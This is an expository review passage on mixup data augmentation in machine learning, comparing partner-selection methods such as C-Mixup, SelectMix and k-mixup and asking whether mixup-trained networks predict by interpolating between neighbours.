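C-Mixup, a 2022 regression method by Yao and colleagues, favours blending examples with similar target values instead of similar inputs. When predicting ages from photographs, it would blend a 30-year-old with a 32-year-old more often than with a 70-year-old. This limits the error in the blended label if the true value only rises or only falls between the two examples, but similar targets don't guarantee an accurate label. For f(x) = x², the inputs −1 and 1 both have the target 1. Blending them equally gives the input 0 a label of 1, although its true value is 0.

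In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot and colleagues still choose partners at random, which avoids the loss of variety that comes from excluding distant ones. They mix similar pairs more strongly by making the distribution of the mixing weight depend on how similar the two examples are.

SelectMix also chooses its partners, but by predicted class instead of distance. It uses cross-validation to find images whose predicted class differs from their given label, and blends each one with an image from the predicted class. It leaves the other images unblended. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, accuracy over the last ten epochs was 64.9% without mixup, 69.5% with mixup and 91.0% with SelectMix.

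Most of that improvement can't come from the choice of partner, because a stronger version of mixup in the same comparison reached 89.9%. SelectMix also adds the predicted class to the target, which partly corrects the wrong label. Its success is therefore evidence that better labels help, but little evidence about whether mixing with neighbours does.

### Distance, labels or dataset size

The distance between partners explains part of the disagreement. In Greenewald and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, closer partners made no real difference when the blends changed the images only slightly, with errors of 5.01% for mixup and 4.98% for k = 32. When the blends changed the images most, the errors were 5.67% for mixup and 4.48% for k = 32, so closer partners mostly repair the harm that heavy blending does. The bound on the label's error predicts this pattern, because λ(1 − λ)D² is largest for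 even blends of distant pairs.

Partners still need to come from different classes, however close they are. Same-class blends failed in the 2017 ablation whether the partners were neighbours or random. k-mixup's gain over mixup on Tiny-ImageNet, its largest among the image datasets, also supports this. With 200 classes and groups of 16, only about 7% of pairs could share a class even with as many same-class matches as possible. Nearly all the blends must have crossed classes, so the gain came from choosing closer partners across classes. The most useful partner seems to be an image of another class that is not too far away.

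The role of dataset size is less clear. Neighbours are farther apart in a small dataset, so random blends should be less accurate. On Iris, mixup hurt performance and k-mixup improved it, and Hongyu Guo and colleagues found that mixup raised the error on CIFAR when they kept only a fifth of the images. But Tiny-ImageNet is larger than CIFAR-10 and still gained more from closer partners. These datasets also differ in their number of classes and dimensions. Nobody seems to have compared pairing rules on different-sized subsets of the same dataset, which would separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

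High dimensions limit what any distance-based rule can do. In Greenewald and colleagues' proof, the typical distance between matched examples shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/d), where d is the number of directions in which the data really vary. With d = 30, raising k from 1 to 16 shortens the distance by only about 9%, ignoring constants. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance means less in high dimensions. Yet matching partners by distance in hidden layers didn't help either. At α = 1, the error was 4.26% with random partners and 4.31% with k = 16. This is the closest to a test of neighbour pairing in feature space, but it covers only pixels and the first residual block.

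### Whether the network predicts from its neighbours

A network could still classify new images by interpolating between neighbours, regardless of how mixup chose its training pairs. Some theory proves that certain nearest-neighbour classifiers generalise well even though they "interpolate", but it uses the word in a different sense, so the shared word alone doesn't make it evidence for this idea. In that theory, a model interpolates if it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, whether or not its training data was blended.

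*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) studies two such classifiers. One divides the space between the training examples into pieces, which are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and predicts a weighted average of the labels at each piece's corners. In one dimension, this means connecting neighbouring points with straight lines. If only one corner of a ten-dimensional piece has a wrong label, a nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on about a tenth of the piece, while this method is wrong on less than a thousandth. As the pieces shrink, the method's expected squared error falls to at most 2/(d + 2) times the variance of the label noise, where d is the number of dimensions.

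Their other classifier averages the labels of the k nearest examples, with weights that grow without limit as the distance approaches zero:

ŷ(x) = Σ_i ‖x_i − x‖^(−γ) y_i / Σ_i ‖x_i − x‖^(−γ)

At γ = 0, every neighbour has equal weight. When γ is above 0, the prediction at a training example is exactly that example's label. Xing, Song and Cheng (2019), in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, prove that a moderate γ does better than equal weights when the dataset is large and each method uses its best k. The benefit first grows and then shrinks as γ increases, and it is smaller in higher dimensions. By their formula, the best γ lowers the excess error by about 4% in 10 dimensions but by less than 1% in 100.

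These guarantees don't carry over to mixup, because they depend on an exact fit to the training labels and on predictions that use only nearby examples. Mixup-trained networks often don't fit their training labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half the CIFAR-10 labels, standard training memorised nearly all the corrupted labels, but a network trained with mixup at α = 32 still disagreed with 86% of them at the end of training. On this task, the mixup network had the lower test error, 12.7% against 44.6%, because it didn't interpolate in Belkin and colleagues' sense.

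Mixup's loss doesn't favour local predictions either. Suppose a truck, two cars and another truck lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Halfway between the cars, interpolating between nearest neighbours gives car a probability of 1. With mixup at α = 1, blends from four pairs land there, and three of those pairs include a truck. Pairs that are further apart get less weight because their blends are spread over a longer segment, but the prediction that minimises the loss still gives car a probability of only 0.75.

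| Pair | Car's share of the target at 1.5 | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The prediction that minimises the mixup loss is the weighted average, 0.75. The two distant trucks lower it even though both nearest neighbours are cars. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* gives all the pairs equal weight, which would make the average 0.625. For photographs, segments between random pairs almost never cross, so the loss alone doesn't determine the prediction at a new image. That prediction also depends on the network's architecture and training, which the theorems don't cover.

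The theorems also assume that distance is defined in a fixed space, where training examples become ever denser. A network's feature space changes during training and depends on the same labels that the classifier would then average. To apply the theorems to mixup, someone would have to prove that a mixup-trained network's output stays close to a local average in that feature space, and that the space has the smoothness the theorems assume.

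There seems to be no direct experimental test of the claim, and the most relevant evidence is mixed at best. Choi and colleagues found that mixup made the representations of similar classes, such as boys and girls, spread into each other's clusters, which should make neighbours less reliable for those classes. A simple test would compare a network's predictions with a vote among the nearest training images in its feature space, after mixup and after standard training. But agreement would prove little, because almost any accurate classifier with well-separated features would agree with that vote. A stronger test would remove a test image's nearest neighbours from the training set, retrain the network, and check whether the prediction for that image changes more than it does after removing the same number of random images from the same classes.
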